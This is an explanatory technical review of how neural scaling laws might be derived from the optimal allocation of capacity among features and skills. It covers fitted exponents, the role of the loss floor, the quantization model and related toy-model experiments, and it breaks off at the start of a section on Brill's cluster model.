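# Deriving neural scaling laws from optimal feature allocation in toy models

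## What is a neural scaling law, and what would it mean to derive one?

A neural scaling law is an empirical rule that relates a neural network's error to its number of parameters (adjustable weights), the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. As any of these grows, the error falls roughly as a power law over many orders of magnitude. Researchers found this by training many networks of different sizes, but there is less agreement about why it holds. One group of explanations assumes that a network has limited capacity, that the useful patterns in its data differ enormously in how often they matter, and that a good network uses its capacity for the patterns that matter most. If this is right, calculating the best allocation of capacity should give the power law, including its exponent.

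The error here is the *loss*, the number that training reduces. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Papers report the average loss over a large amount of unseen text, in units called nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gave one tenth, and zero if it gave a probability of one.

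A power law for the loss has the form

L = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Suppose that a network with one million parameters has a loss of 4, one with a hundred million has a loss of 2, and one with ten billion has a loss of 1. Each hundredfold increase in size halves the loss. Taking logarithms turns the formula into log L = log A − α log N, so on a plot with logarithmic axes the three points lie on a straight line of slope −α. Here α is log 2 / log 100, or about 0.15. The slope is the number that a theory has to explain. Each resource has its own exponent: α_N for parameters, α_D for training data, and α_m for width, the number of dimensions in the network's internal vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

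### The measured exponents

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformer language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors. When only model size limited performance, the loss fell as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent α_N of about 0.076. When data was the limit, the exponent α_D was about 0.095. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about nine thousand times as many parameters.

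A pure power law approaches zero, but a language model's loss cannot, because text is partly unpredictable. No model can be sure, for example, which name a novelist will pick for a character. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the curve must flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their data. The loss that would remain at infinite scale is the *irreducible loss*, L_∞, and the rest is the reducible loss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) identified the irreducible loss with the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability of the source itself, and the reducible loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the source exactly. They included L_∞ in their fits for images,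 video and mathematics, and got parameter exponents between 0.13 and 0.24. For language they left it out, because even the largest models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of text, and got an exponent of 0.070.

Hoffmann and colleagues put the constant back in 2022, in the study that produced the model Chinchilla. They fitted

L(N, D) = L_∞ + A / N^(α_N) + B / D^(α_D)

where D is the number of training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of those training runs from the coloured dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original optimizer had stopped too early, which mostly distorted the constant and the data exponent. The new fit gave α_N = 0.348 and α_D = 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, above a floor of 1.817 nats.

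Later papers have used both kinds of fit. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fitted Pythia, a family of openly released language models, without a constant and left out the largest model because it did not follow the trend. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula, which includes a constant, to Farseer, a published grid of 404 runs, and to its own grid of 134 runs.

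| Fit to language models | L_∞ | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Henighan and colleagues | none | 0.070 | – |
| Michaud and colleagues, Pythia | none | 0.083 | – |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues, own grid | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

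### How the constant changes the exponent

The parameter exponents in the table cluster near 0.08 without a constant and near 0.3 with one. An invented example shows how much the constant alone can change them. In it, three models have 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters and losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20. We subtract an assumed constant from each loss, then draw a straight line on logarithmic axes through the first and last remainders.

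| Assumed L_∞ | Remainders | Exponent | Predicted loss at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00, 2.50, 2.20 | 0.07 | 1.61 |
| 1.00 | 2.00, 1.50, 1.20 | 0.11 | 1.72 |
| 1.75 | 1.25, 0.75, 0.45 | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 2.00 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35 | 2.04 |

The measurements are the same in every row, yet the exponent grows fivefold. The middle model helps somewhat in choosing the constant, since only 1.75 puts all three points exactly on one line. But the lines for the other constants differ from its loss by just 2 or 3 percent, and a little noise would hide that difference over such a short range.

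Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, ran a realistic version of this exercise. They took the refitted Chinchilla formula, in which the reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.178, and simulated training runs at the small sizes that Kaplan's group had used. They then fitted a power law with no constant, counting compute as Kaplan's group had, and got an exponent of 0.069, compared with the 0.057 that Kaplan's group had measured. Some of the drop from 0.178 comes from the way of counting compute and from the small sizes, so leaving out the constant explains only part of it.

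Whether the fitted curve includes a constant for the loss floor changes which toy model seems to match. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a network learns whole skills in order of frequency. A fit without a constant gives a parameter exponent of 0.083, which favours this model because it implies skill frequencies that fall off almost exactly as word frequencies do. The match is awkward, though, because the model's derivation concerns the loss above the floor, while the 0.083 comes from a fit to the whole loss. A fit with a constant favours the account in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), where the network stores every feature in overlapping directions and the loss falls as one over the width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the exponent in parameters is one third.

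Including a constant does not settle the matter either, because the data barely pin it down. Videau and colleagues added one more exponent, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D) = L_∞ + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

This form predicted held-out runs better than the original on both grids. It also lowered the constant from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer grid and from 1.75 to 1.14 on their own. With unlimited data, its parameter exponent is αk, about 0.13 and 0.23 on the two grids, compared with 0.27 and 0.34 in the ordinary fit. They argue that the fits differ because no run reaches the scale at which the loss levels off, so the data determine the total loss but not its split into a decaying part and a floor.

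*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examines the same weakness in four published sets of training runs. It searches for alternative constants and exponents that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss at larger scale differed by factors of 14 to 146. A poor optimizer explains part of this spread, but in a synthetic example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. A fitted exponent of 0.35 is therefore not enough on its own to distinguish a theory that predicts 0.33 from one that predicts 0.25.

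### Explanations from the shape of the data

Two older explanations rely on the geometry of the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that real data occupy only a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of possible inputs, and that a network approximates a smooth function on it. Roughly, N parameters can divide a surface of dimension d into N patches of side N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation on each patch has an error proportional to the side squared, and the loss squares that error, which gives an exponent of 4/d. An exponent of 0.076 would imply a d of about 53, and 0.348 would imply about 11, so the constant matters here too. The other explanation comes from kernel methods, which are simpler learners that predict by weighted comparison with their training examples. The comparison function splits into independent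 components of unequal strength, and these strengths form its spectrum. If the spectrum decays as a power law, so does the loss, and in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) the spectrum needs to follow a power law only approximately. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) connects the two ideas, since in linear models the decay of the spectrum is closely related to the dimension of the manifold.

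In kernel explanations, a power law in the loss comes from a power law already present in the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, call this the mainstream view and argue instead that generic mechanisms fix the exponents regardless of the details of the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) provides some independent support for their doubt. It reports scaling laws in networks trained on random walks over graphs, including cases where the data have no power-law correlations.

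### Features, Zipf's law and toy models

Derivations based on capacity treat the data as a long list of features. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can represent, such as the text being in French, a bracket still being open, or the subject being tennis. Features are sparse, which means that only a few apply to any given passage. These derivations usually assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with probability p_i proportional to i^(−a), where a is the frequency exponent. The thousandth feature then occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one if a = 1, and a millionth as often if a = 2.

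The case a = 1 is Zipf's law, a well-known regularity in word frequencies. Most of the theories here rely on the hypothesis that it extends to features or skills. An infinite list of features cannot follow Zipf's law exactly, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Models with an infinite list therefore set a above 1, as Michaud and colleagues do for skills and *Effective Frontiers* (2026) does for "atomic patterns".

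Nobody can list the features of real text, so theorists work with toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose statistics they choose. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, the input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is present with probability p_i. When present, its number is drawn at random between 0 and 2, and otherwise it is zero. The sum of the p_i is E, the average number of active features per input. The network must compress the n numbers into a hidden space of much smaller width m and then reconstruct them, rather than predict the next token as a language model does. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

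Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a model closer to language in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. A bigram model predicts each token from the one before it. Theirs has Zipf-like token frequencies and represents tokens by fixed random vectors of limited width. They derived its prediction error as a function of width, vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. So limited width can produce a scaling law without any contribution from training dynamics.

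### Deriving the law from the best solution

To derive a scaling law from the optimal solution, a theorist fixes a budget, such as N parameters or m dimensions, and considers every arrangement that the budget allows: which features the network stores, in which directions, and how strongly. Call the set of these arrangements Θ_N. The lowest loss that any of them reaches is

L*(N) = min L(θ), over all θ in Θ_N

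The theorist then works out how L*(N) − L_∞ falls as the budget grows. If it falls as a power of N, the result is a scaling law, and its exponent is a function of the assumptions, such as the value of a.

Suppose three features occur in 50, 30 and 20 percent of inputs, never together, and a network incurs a loss of one whenever a feature it hasn't stored occurs. If the network has room for one feature, its average loss is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8 depending on which it stores, so it should store the most common. With room for two, the best loss is 0.2, and with room for three it is zero. We can work this out without training a network, because swapping a stored feature for a rarer one can only raise the loss. In richer models, a network can also store a feature partially or let several features share a dimension, which makes the minimum loss harder to find.

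Within such a model, L*(N) is a lower bound on a trained network's loss, and training may not get close to it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* argues that in many cases, smaller models do worse because training does not find a good solution, even though the network is large enough to express one. Choosing the best optimizer and settings separately at each size might then remove the power law in N altogether. A capacity theory instead implies that the power law should survive perfect training and follow L*(N) exactly. Researchers can test this disagreement by measuring how the slope changes as they tune each size of model more carefully.

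## How does learning skills in order of frequency produce a power law?

In the simplest allocation problem, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and every skill takes up the same amount of room. The loss then depends only on which skills are missing. Michaud and colleagues built their quantization model on this idea. They call the skills *quanta*, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete packets. A quantum is an indivisible piece of a network's ability, such as retrieving a particular fact or carrying out the addition needed to continue the text "2534 + 7261 =". (Engineers also use "quantization" for storing a network's weights at low precision, which is unrelated.)

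### The hypotheses

The model consists of three conjectures about prediction problems such as text:

- *Discreteness.* The problem breaks down into a list of skills. A network has either learned a given skill or not, and its loss depends only on which skills it has learned.
- *Order.* Some skills reduce the loss more than others, so the list has a natural order of usefulness. A network trained as well as possible learns the skills in that order, and a bigger network gets further down the list.
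- *Power-law frequencies.* The skill of rank k helps to predict a fraction p_k of all tokens, and p_k is proportional to k^(−a).

Under the order hypothesis, a network's loss depends only on K, the number of skills it has learned. A larger network has all the skills of a smaller one plus some rarer ones. This is a strong claim, because a larger network might instead solve the same problems in a different way. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to future studies of what happens inside networks.

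### From frequencies to the loss curve

Suppose that every token depends on exactly one skill. The network's loss on the token is b if it lacks the skill and c, a smaller number, if it has it. Let b and c be the same for all skills. A network with the first K skills then has an average loss of

L_K = c · (p_1 + … + p_K) + b · (p_(K+1) + p_(K+2) + …)

The probabilities add up to one, so this simplifies to

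L_K = c + (b − c) · Σ_(k>K) p_k

The constant c is the irreducible loss. The excess loss is the gain from learning one skill, b − c, times the share of tokens whose skill the model has not yet learned. That share is the tail of the frequency distribution beyond rank K.

To find the tail, write p_k = k^(−a) / ζ(a), where ζ(a) is the sum 1 + 2^(−a) + 3^(−a) + …. The area under the curve x^(−a) approximates the sum of the missing terms:

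Σ_(k>K) k^(−a) ≈ ∫ from K to ∞ of x^(−a) dx = K^(−(a−1)) / (a−1)

The terms decrease steadily, so the exact sum lies between this approximation and the same expression with K + 1 in place of K. The excess loss therefore falls as K^(−(a−1)).

The exponent is a − 1 rather than a because each rare skill matters little, but there are many of them. The K skills between rank K and rank 2K each have a frequency of roughly K^(−a), so together they account for about K · K^(−a) = K^(−(a − 1)) of the tokens.

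If a = 2, the ten most common skills cover all but 5.8% of tokens, the first hundred all but 0.6%, and the first thousand all but 0.06%. The uncovered share falls much more slowly when a is close to 1. If a = 1.083, a network with the thousand most common skills still lacks the skill needed for 54% of tokens. The share is 30% with a million skills and 17% with a billion.

The last step goes from skills to parameters. Assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, s. A network with N parameters then has room for K = N/s skills, so

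L(N) − L_∞ ∝ (N/s)^(−(a−1))

and the parameter exponent is α_N = a − 1.

To halve the reducible loss, a network has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α_N). If α_N is 0.4, that factor is 2^2.5, or about 6. If α_N is 0.083, the value from the Pythia fit, it is about 4,200. The factor is larger in the second case because the remaining loss is spread over far more skills, although each new skill takes no more capacity to learn.

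### Earlier and later versions

Two years earlier, Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) had analysed a closely related model. Each example shows one feature from an infinite list, with a label. The learner memorizes the labels it has seen and makes an error whenever a new feature appears. After n examples the chance of an error is Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n, and if the feature frequencies follow a power law, so does this error, with an exponent of (a − 1)/a. The model covers only scaling with the amount of data, and Hutter notes that scaling with model size is a different matter. Michaud and colleagues, who call it arguably the closest work to theirs, added the argument about parameters and the experiments on real networks. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that the formula also arose independently in research on how people learn debugging, assembly and repair work.

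*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeats this derivation to explain why a bigger model should help more when there is more unique text to train on. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to argue that an architecture able to express more kinds of computation learns more skills with the same resources. In the basic derivation above, reducing the resources each skill needs by the same factor only multiplies the excess loss by a constant. An architecture would change the exponent only if it helped more with rare skills than with common ones, or the reverse.

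### Skills of unequal value or cost

It is unlikely that every skill is worth the same amount. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues work out what happens if a network that lacks a skill falls back on overall token frequencies, so that its loss on the relevant token is −ln p_k, and if learning the skill brings that loss to zero. Rare skills are then worth more than common ones. The excess loss becomes

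L_K − L_∞ ∝ K^(−(a−1)) · (ln K + constant)

which is the old power law times a slowly growing logarithm. For very large K the logarithm hardly affects the slope, and in this sense the result is still approximately a power law.

Over realistic ranges, though, the logarithm is not negligible. The exponent measured near a given K would be a − 1 − 1/(ln K + c), where c = 1/(a−1) + ln ζ(a)/a. With a = 1.4 and a thousand learned skills, the measured exponent would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. With a = 1.083 and a million skills, it would be about 0.048 instead of 0.083. Relative to a − 1, the logarithm therefore matters most in the regime that language models seem to occupy.

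The logarithm disappears if learning a skill multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, the skill reduces the loss by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, on every relevant token, however rare. The shape of the curve depends only on these reductions, so equal reductions give a pure power law even though the losses differ from skill to skill. A reduction that grew as a power of the skill's rank would matter more, because it would change the exponent.

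Unequal cost also changes the exponent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, let the cost of skill k grow as k^δ. The first K skills then take up about K^(1+δ) parameters, and the exponent becomes

α_N = (a − 1) / (1 + δ)

A measured exponent of 0.083 could thus come from a = 1.083 if every skill takes the same resources to learn, or from a ≈ 1.17 if the resources needed grow in proportion to the skill's rank, and the scaling curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

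When skills need different numbers of parameters, learning them in order of frequency is no longer best. A network with a fixed number of parameters does best if it first learns the skills with the highest gain per parameter, weighted by frequency. Minniti and colleagues reach a similar rule from an approximation to gradient descent, the standard training procedure. In their account, a network learns a skill sooner if more examples need it and if it is easier to build from the skills the network already has. For instance, computing x^8 is much easier for a network that can already square a number.

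One proposed reason why skill frequencies might follow a power law is that specialized skills build on general ones, so each deeper level has more skills, and each of them is rarer. If every level has twice as many skills as the one above, and each skill is 2.3 times rarer, the frequencies follow a power law with exponent a = ln 2.3 / ln 2, or about 1.2. The exponent depends on how fast the frequencies fall relative to how fast the number of skills grows.

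### An experiment with known skills

Michaud and colleagues checked that the mechanism works in an actual network by building a dataset with the required structure, called *multitask sparse parity*. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Only one of them is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. The remaining 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among these 100, and the correct answer depends on whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. The network has to learn the positions from examples. Subtask i occurs with probability proportional to i^(−1.4), so the theory predicts a parameter exponent of 0.4.

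Someone who knows only two of the three positions in a parity subtask can do no better than guess. Discreteness is therefore built into the task, and the experiment tests only whether networks learn the subtasks in order of frequency and whether the average loss then follows the predicted curve.

They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps on fresh examples. Networks failed at each subtask below a rough threshold size and succeeded above it. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all subtasks fell as an approximate power law because it combined hundreds of sudden improvements at different network sizes. The curve for parameters was noisier than the one for data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

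When they repeated the experiment with other values of a, the curves still looked like power laws, but the measured exponent α_N did not exactly match the predicted a − 1. It was too low when a − 1 was small and too high when a − 1 was large. They suggest that network size affects both how much the network can hold and how well the optimizer works.

The loss should also fall faster than the formula for an infinite list predicts, because the tail sum stops at rank 500. With a = 1.4, a network that had learned exactly the 50 most common subtasks would have a local exponent of 0.66 instead of 0.4. This effect is strongest when a is close to 1, which is where the measured exponents were too low, so it makes the shortfall harder to explain. Presumably the larger networks used their extra parameters less efficiently than they would if every subtask took the same number of parameters.

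Minniti and colleagues got a closer match in a variant with 504 tasks, in which parities combine into trees and rarer tasks build on more common ones. They set a − 1 to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.339, trained networks with widths from 8 to 512, and measured exponents of 0.203, 0.259 and 0.320. These results are encouraging, but they come from only one random seed. In the steepest case, they also had to use earlier checkpoints for some networks, because the networks later became unstable and temporarily lost tasks they had learned.

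### Tokens that need one skill and tokens that need many

In the parity task, each input needs one known skill. To see whether language models behave similarly, Michaud and colleagues ran Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of held-out text and recorded the loss on every token. In the simplest version of the theory, these losses would form two groups, one around b and one around c, and increasing model size would move tokens from the high group to the low one.

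Losses near zero were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size, but there was no second peak. The near-zero tokens contributed little to the average, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 7 nats). This is evidence against only the simplest version. Some tokens are much less predictable than others whatever the model has learned, so b and c must differ from token to token, and this variation alone could blur two peaks into one broad spread.

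As model size increased, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size and changed little elsewhere. More typically, the loss on a token fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token *monogenic* if its prediction depends on a single skill and *polygenic* if it depends on many. Most tokens in natural text appear to be polygenic.

The derivation still holds for polygenic tokens if each skill takes a fixed amount off the loss of every token that uses it, whatever other skills the network has. The average excess loss is then still a sum over missing skills weighted by frequency, and the same tail appears. But skills may not add up in this way. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on tasks whose answer combines two parities through a logical NAND (false only when both inputs are true). The lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits with neither parity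 known, 0.5 bits with one, and zero with both, so the second parity learned reduces the loss more than the first. The loss on a token like this falls in stages. In one task, the network learned one parity at step 750, stayed near 0.5 bits for thousands of steps, and learned the other only at step 12,550.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that they had only one training run per model size, so some of the sudden drops might have been noise. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that "there is an underlying discreteness to *everything* that models learn." Since language models typically improve gradually, they added, it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden discrete skills.

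### Steps beneath a smooth curve

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest search for such steps so far in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. To study the effect of model size, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each and tracked the loss on individual tokens across sizes. They fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss, an S-shaped curve which here drops from a high plateau to a lower one. The centre of the drop marks the size at which models learn the token.

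The drops had similar shapes once aligned, and their centres followed an approximate power law. Wang and colleagues placed a copy of the average drop at each centre, and the sum closely matched the rate at which the overall loss fell. The procedure worked for both training steps and the amount of data. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same point in training across random seeds, which makes noise a less likely explanation. On average, models learned common tokens earlier than rare ones.

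This is good evidence that the smooth total hides events at many different scales, but weaker evidence that skills are indivisible. A sigmoid can have only one drop, so a token that improves in three stages is still assigned one drop, and a token that improves gradually is assigned a wide one. Wang and colleagues present the curve as a simple tool for locating the main event and do not claim that learning follows it exactly. The models also differed in size by a factor of only about 15, compared with more than 300 for the Pythia models, so a token had less opportunity to improve at several sizes.

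They also did not measure the frequencies of skills. They took the distribution of learning points from the same loss curves that they then reconstructed, so the result does not show that a − 1 sets the slope. An experiment on artificial data comes closer to testing cause and effect. They trained a network on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, where longer expressions are harder. When all lengths were equally common, the loss fell almost in a straight line instead of as a power law, so the shape of the curve does depend on the mix of difficulties in the data.

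Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) studied polygenic tokens in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. These tokens benefit from several skills, so their loss curves mix the skills' effects. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in a token's loss into parts that come from movement along different directions in the network's weight space. They chose directions in which the loss has high curvature, then grouped tokens whose losses changed at the same time along the same direction.

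The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves revealed which digit of the answer a token belonged to, but not whether the sum involved carrying a one. At most 51% of the tokens in any such group involved a carry, compared with 97% in one of the POLCA groups. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had levelled off, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

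In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. But these are small models, and Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the right choice of directions as an open question, since one direction may mix several concepts. For each direction, they also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, about half of the tokens in both experiments. That filtering makes sense when looking for skills, but the groups can't be used to estimate what share of all learning happens in steps.

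Another test of discreteness measures how much accuracy a description loses when it allows only all-or-nothing units. Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English number names, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They divided the effect of each stretch of training into units that either apply to a given prediction or do not. In the network's three layers, these units accounted for 53%, 53% and 45% of the variation in the training signal. A standard decomposition with the same number of components, but with graded and possibly negative strengths, accounted for 79%, 75% and 78%. Much of what the network learned does not fit neatly into on-off units, even in a task with simple, known rules.

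Discrete-looking behaviour can also arise from skills that improve continuously. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which each skill's level rises gradually from 0 to 1 and skills compete for the same parameters. Sometimes one skill starts improving quickly only when a more common one is finished. In simulations with frequency exponents of 1, 2 and 4, this clear sequence seemed to appear only for steep power laws and the first few skills. Other skills improved along smoother curves. The quantization model needs an exponent *a* close to 1 for language, at the smooth end of that range.

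### Is there a single order?

The derivation depends on skills being discrete and on networks learning them in a common order. If two networks of different sizes learned different sets of skills, the number of skills alone would not determine the loss. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a common order using 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, finding the capital of a country or doing multi-step arithmetic. They recorded when models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed a fixed accuracy on each task during training.

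The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models (1 would mean an identical order) and a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and more complex reasoning came late. However, the orders agreed only when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, not at a fraction of each model's own best score. Tasks that combine simpler ones usually emerged after their parts, whereas the quantization model treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues had suggested that a network of dependencies might describe skills better than a list. The study examined order during training, so it bears only indirectly on whether larger models have the skills of smaller ones plus some rarer ones.

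Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of model size in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They began with a toy problem they could solve exactly, a mixture of regression tasks in which a network has to compress its input into N directions. The best network keeps the N directions with the highest utility, which is how often a task occurs times how much the direction matters for that task. A larger network therefore keeps every direction a smaller one keeps and adds directions of lower utility. This proves the order hypothesis for the toy problem, with utility in place of frequency.

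They then trained OLMo language models, whose training code is public, at sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed artificial tasks into the ordinary text at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, as the order hypothesis predicts.

Besides having room for more skills, the larger networks in Huang and colleagues' experiments forgot less of a rare task between its appearances. The researchers kept the total number of examples of a task constant but delivered them in bunches, up to 100 examples every 100 batches of training data instead of one per batch. Larger gaps between bunches led to a higher loss on the task. The small toy networks learned a little of a rare task each time it appeared, but updates from common tasks overwrote it before the next appearance. The larger ones retained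 enough to build on. In the language models, updates from ordinary text also disturbed the rare task more in a model with 20 million parameters than in one with a billion. The derivation treats the number of skills that N parameters can hold as simple storage, but that number thus also depends on how well a network retains rare skills while it trains on everything else.

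## What is the best way to divide a fixed capacity among features?

In the quantization model, each skill takes up a fixed amount of capacity, and giving more capacity to a skill the network already has does nothing. Much of what a network learns probably improves gradually instead. For example, a network could predict the temperature from the date roughly with a few parameters, and more accurately with many. A network with fixed capacity must then balance refining common features against starting to learn rarer ones. The best allocation still gives a power law, but its exponent can come from either the feature frequencies or the rate at which a single feature improves.

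### Equal marginal benefit

Let c_i be the capacity that feature i receives, counted in parameters, neurons or whatever else is scarce. Suppose that the loss on inputs containing the feature falls as c_i^(−g). The exponent g measures diminishing returns. Doubling the capacity halves the feature's loss if g = 1, but lowers it by only 7% if g = 0.1. Each feature counts in proportion to its frequency p_i, so the problem is to

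minimise L = Σ p_i c_i^(−g), subject to Σ c_i = N

At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so an extra unit must be worth the same wherever it goes. Its value to feature i is minus the derivative of that feature's term, which gives

g · p_i · c_i^(−(1+g)) = λ for every i

The common value λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it shrinks as the budget grows. Solving for c_i gives

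c_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+g))

Suppose two features occur with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, g = 1, and the budget is 30 units. The rule divides capacity in the ratio of the square roots of the frequencies, which is 2 to 1, so the features get 20 and 10 units. The loss is 0.8/20 + 0.2/10 = 0.060. An equal split gives 0.067, and so does a split in proportion to frequency, with 24 and 6 units. Common features should get more capacity than rare ones, but less than a proportional split would give them.

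### Two sources for the exponent

If p_i is proportional to i^(−a), then c_i is proportional to i^(−s), where s = a/(1+g). One adjustment is necessary. The formula c^(−g) goes to infinity as c goes to zero, whereas ignoring a feature costs only a finite amount. So let the loss on a feature be 1 whenever it has less than one unit of capacity. The rarest features then get nothing, and capacity runs out at some rank R. If feature R gets about one unit, feature i gets about (R/i)^s, and the budget is

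N ≈ R^s · S, where S = 1 + 2^(−s) + … + R^(−s)

The loss has one part from the R stored features and one from the features that get nothing:

L ∝ R^(−sg) · S + R^(−(a−1)) / (a−1)

The second part is the same tail as in the quantization model. The rest depends on whether the sum S keeps growing as R increases.

If a − 1 is smaller than g, then s is below 1 and S grows as R^(1−s). The budget is then proportional to R, so ten times the capacity stores about ten times as many features. Both parts of the loss fall as R^(−(a−1)), so L ∝ N^(−(a−1)). The quantization model has the same exponent, although here no feature is learned completely.

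If a − 1 > g, then s is above 1 and S approaches a fixed number. The most common features then get a fixed share of the budget however large it becomes, and R grows as N^((1+g)/a), which is slower than N. The loss on the stored features falls as N^(−g) and the loss on the missing ones falls faster, so L ∝ N^(−g).

The exponent is therefore the smaller of a − 1 and g. When the two are equal, the loss falls as N^(−g) times (ln N)^(1+g).

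With the adjustment above, the first unit of capacity doesn't reduce a feature's loss, because 1^(−g) = 1. In the exact minimum, every stored feature therefore gets at least (1+g)^(1/g) units, which is 2 when g = 1. This changes the constants but not the exponents. As a numerical check, the table gives the exact minimum loss for g = 1 and two values of a, as a fraction of the loss with no capacity.

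| Budget N | Features stored, a = 1.5 | Loss, a = 1.5 | Features stored, a = 3 | Loss, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 164 | 0.105 | 36 | 0.00464 |
| 10,000 | 1,450 | 0.0374 | 161 | 0.000517 |
| 100,000 | 13,600 | 0.0126 | 729 | 0.0000544 |
| 1,000,000 | 131,000 | 0.00414 | 3,350 | 0.00000557 |

For a = 1.5, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.5, and the slopes between successive rows are 0.45, 0.47 and 0.48. For a = 3, it predicts 1, and the slopes are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. As expected, the share of capacity that goes to the most common feature falls from 9% to 1.4% as N grows from a thousand to a million when a = 1.5, but only from 44% to 39% when a = 3. At a million units, features without any capacity cause half of the remaining loss when a = 1.5 and less than 1% when a = 3.

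In the limit of large g, each feature becomes an all-or-nothing skill. The loss c^(−g) drops almost to zero as soon as a feature has slightly more than one unit of capacity, and the minimum worthwhile capacity, (1+g)^(1/g), shrinks to 1. The allocation also becomes more even. With a = 1.5, the most common feature gets 178 times as much capacity as the thousandth if g = 1, 2.6 times as much if g = 10, and 1.1 times as much if g = 100. In the limit, N units store the N most common features with one unit each, which is the quantization model.

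### Brill's model of clusters

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) introduced this allocation problem to explain neural scaling, and derived both exponents from a model of the data in which possible inputs are points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both. Linked points form clusters, and each cluster is a subtask with its own function to learn.

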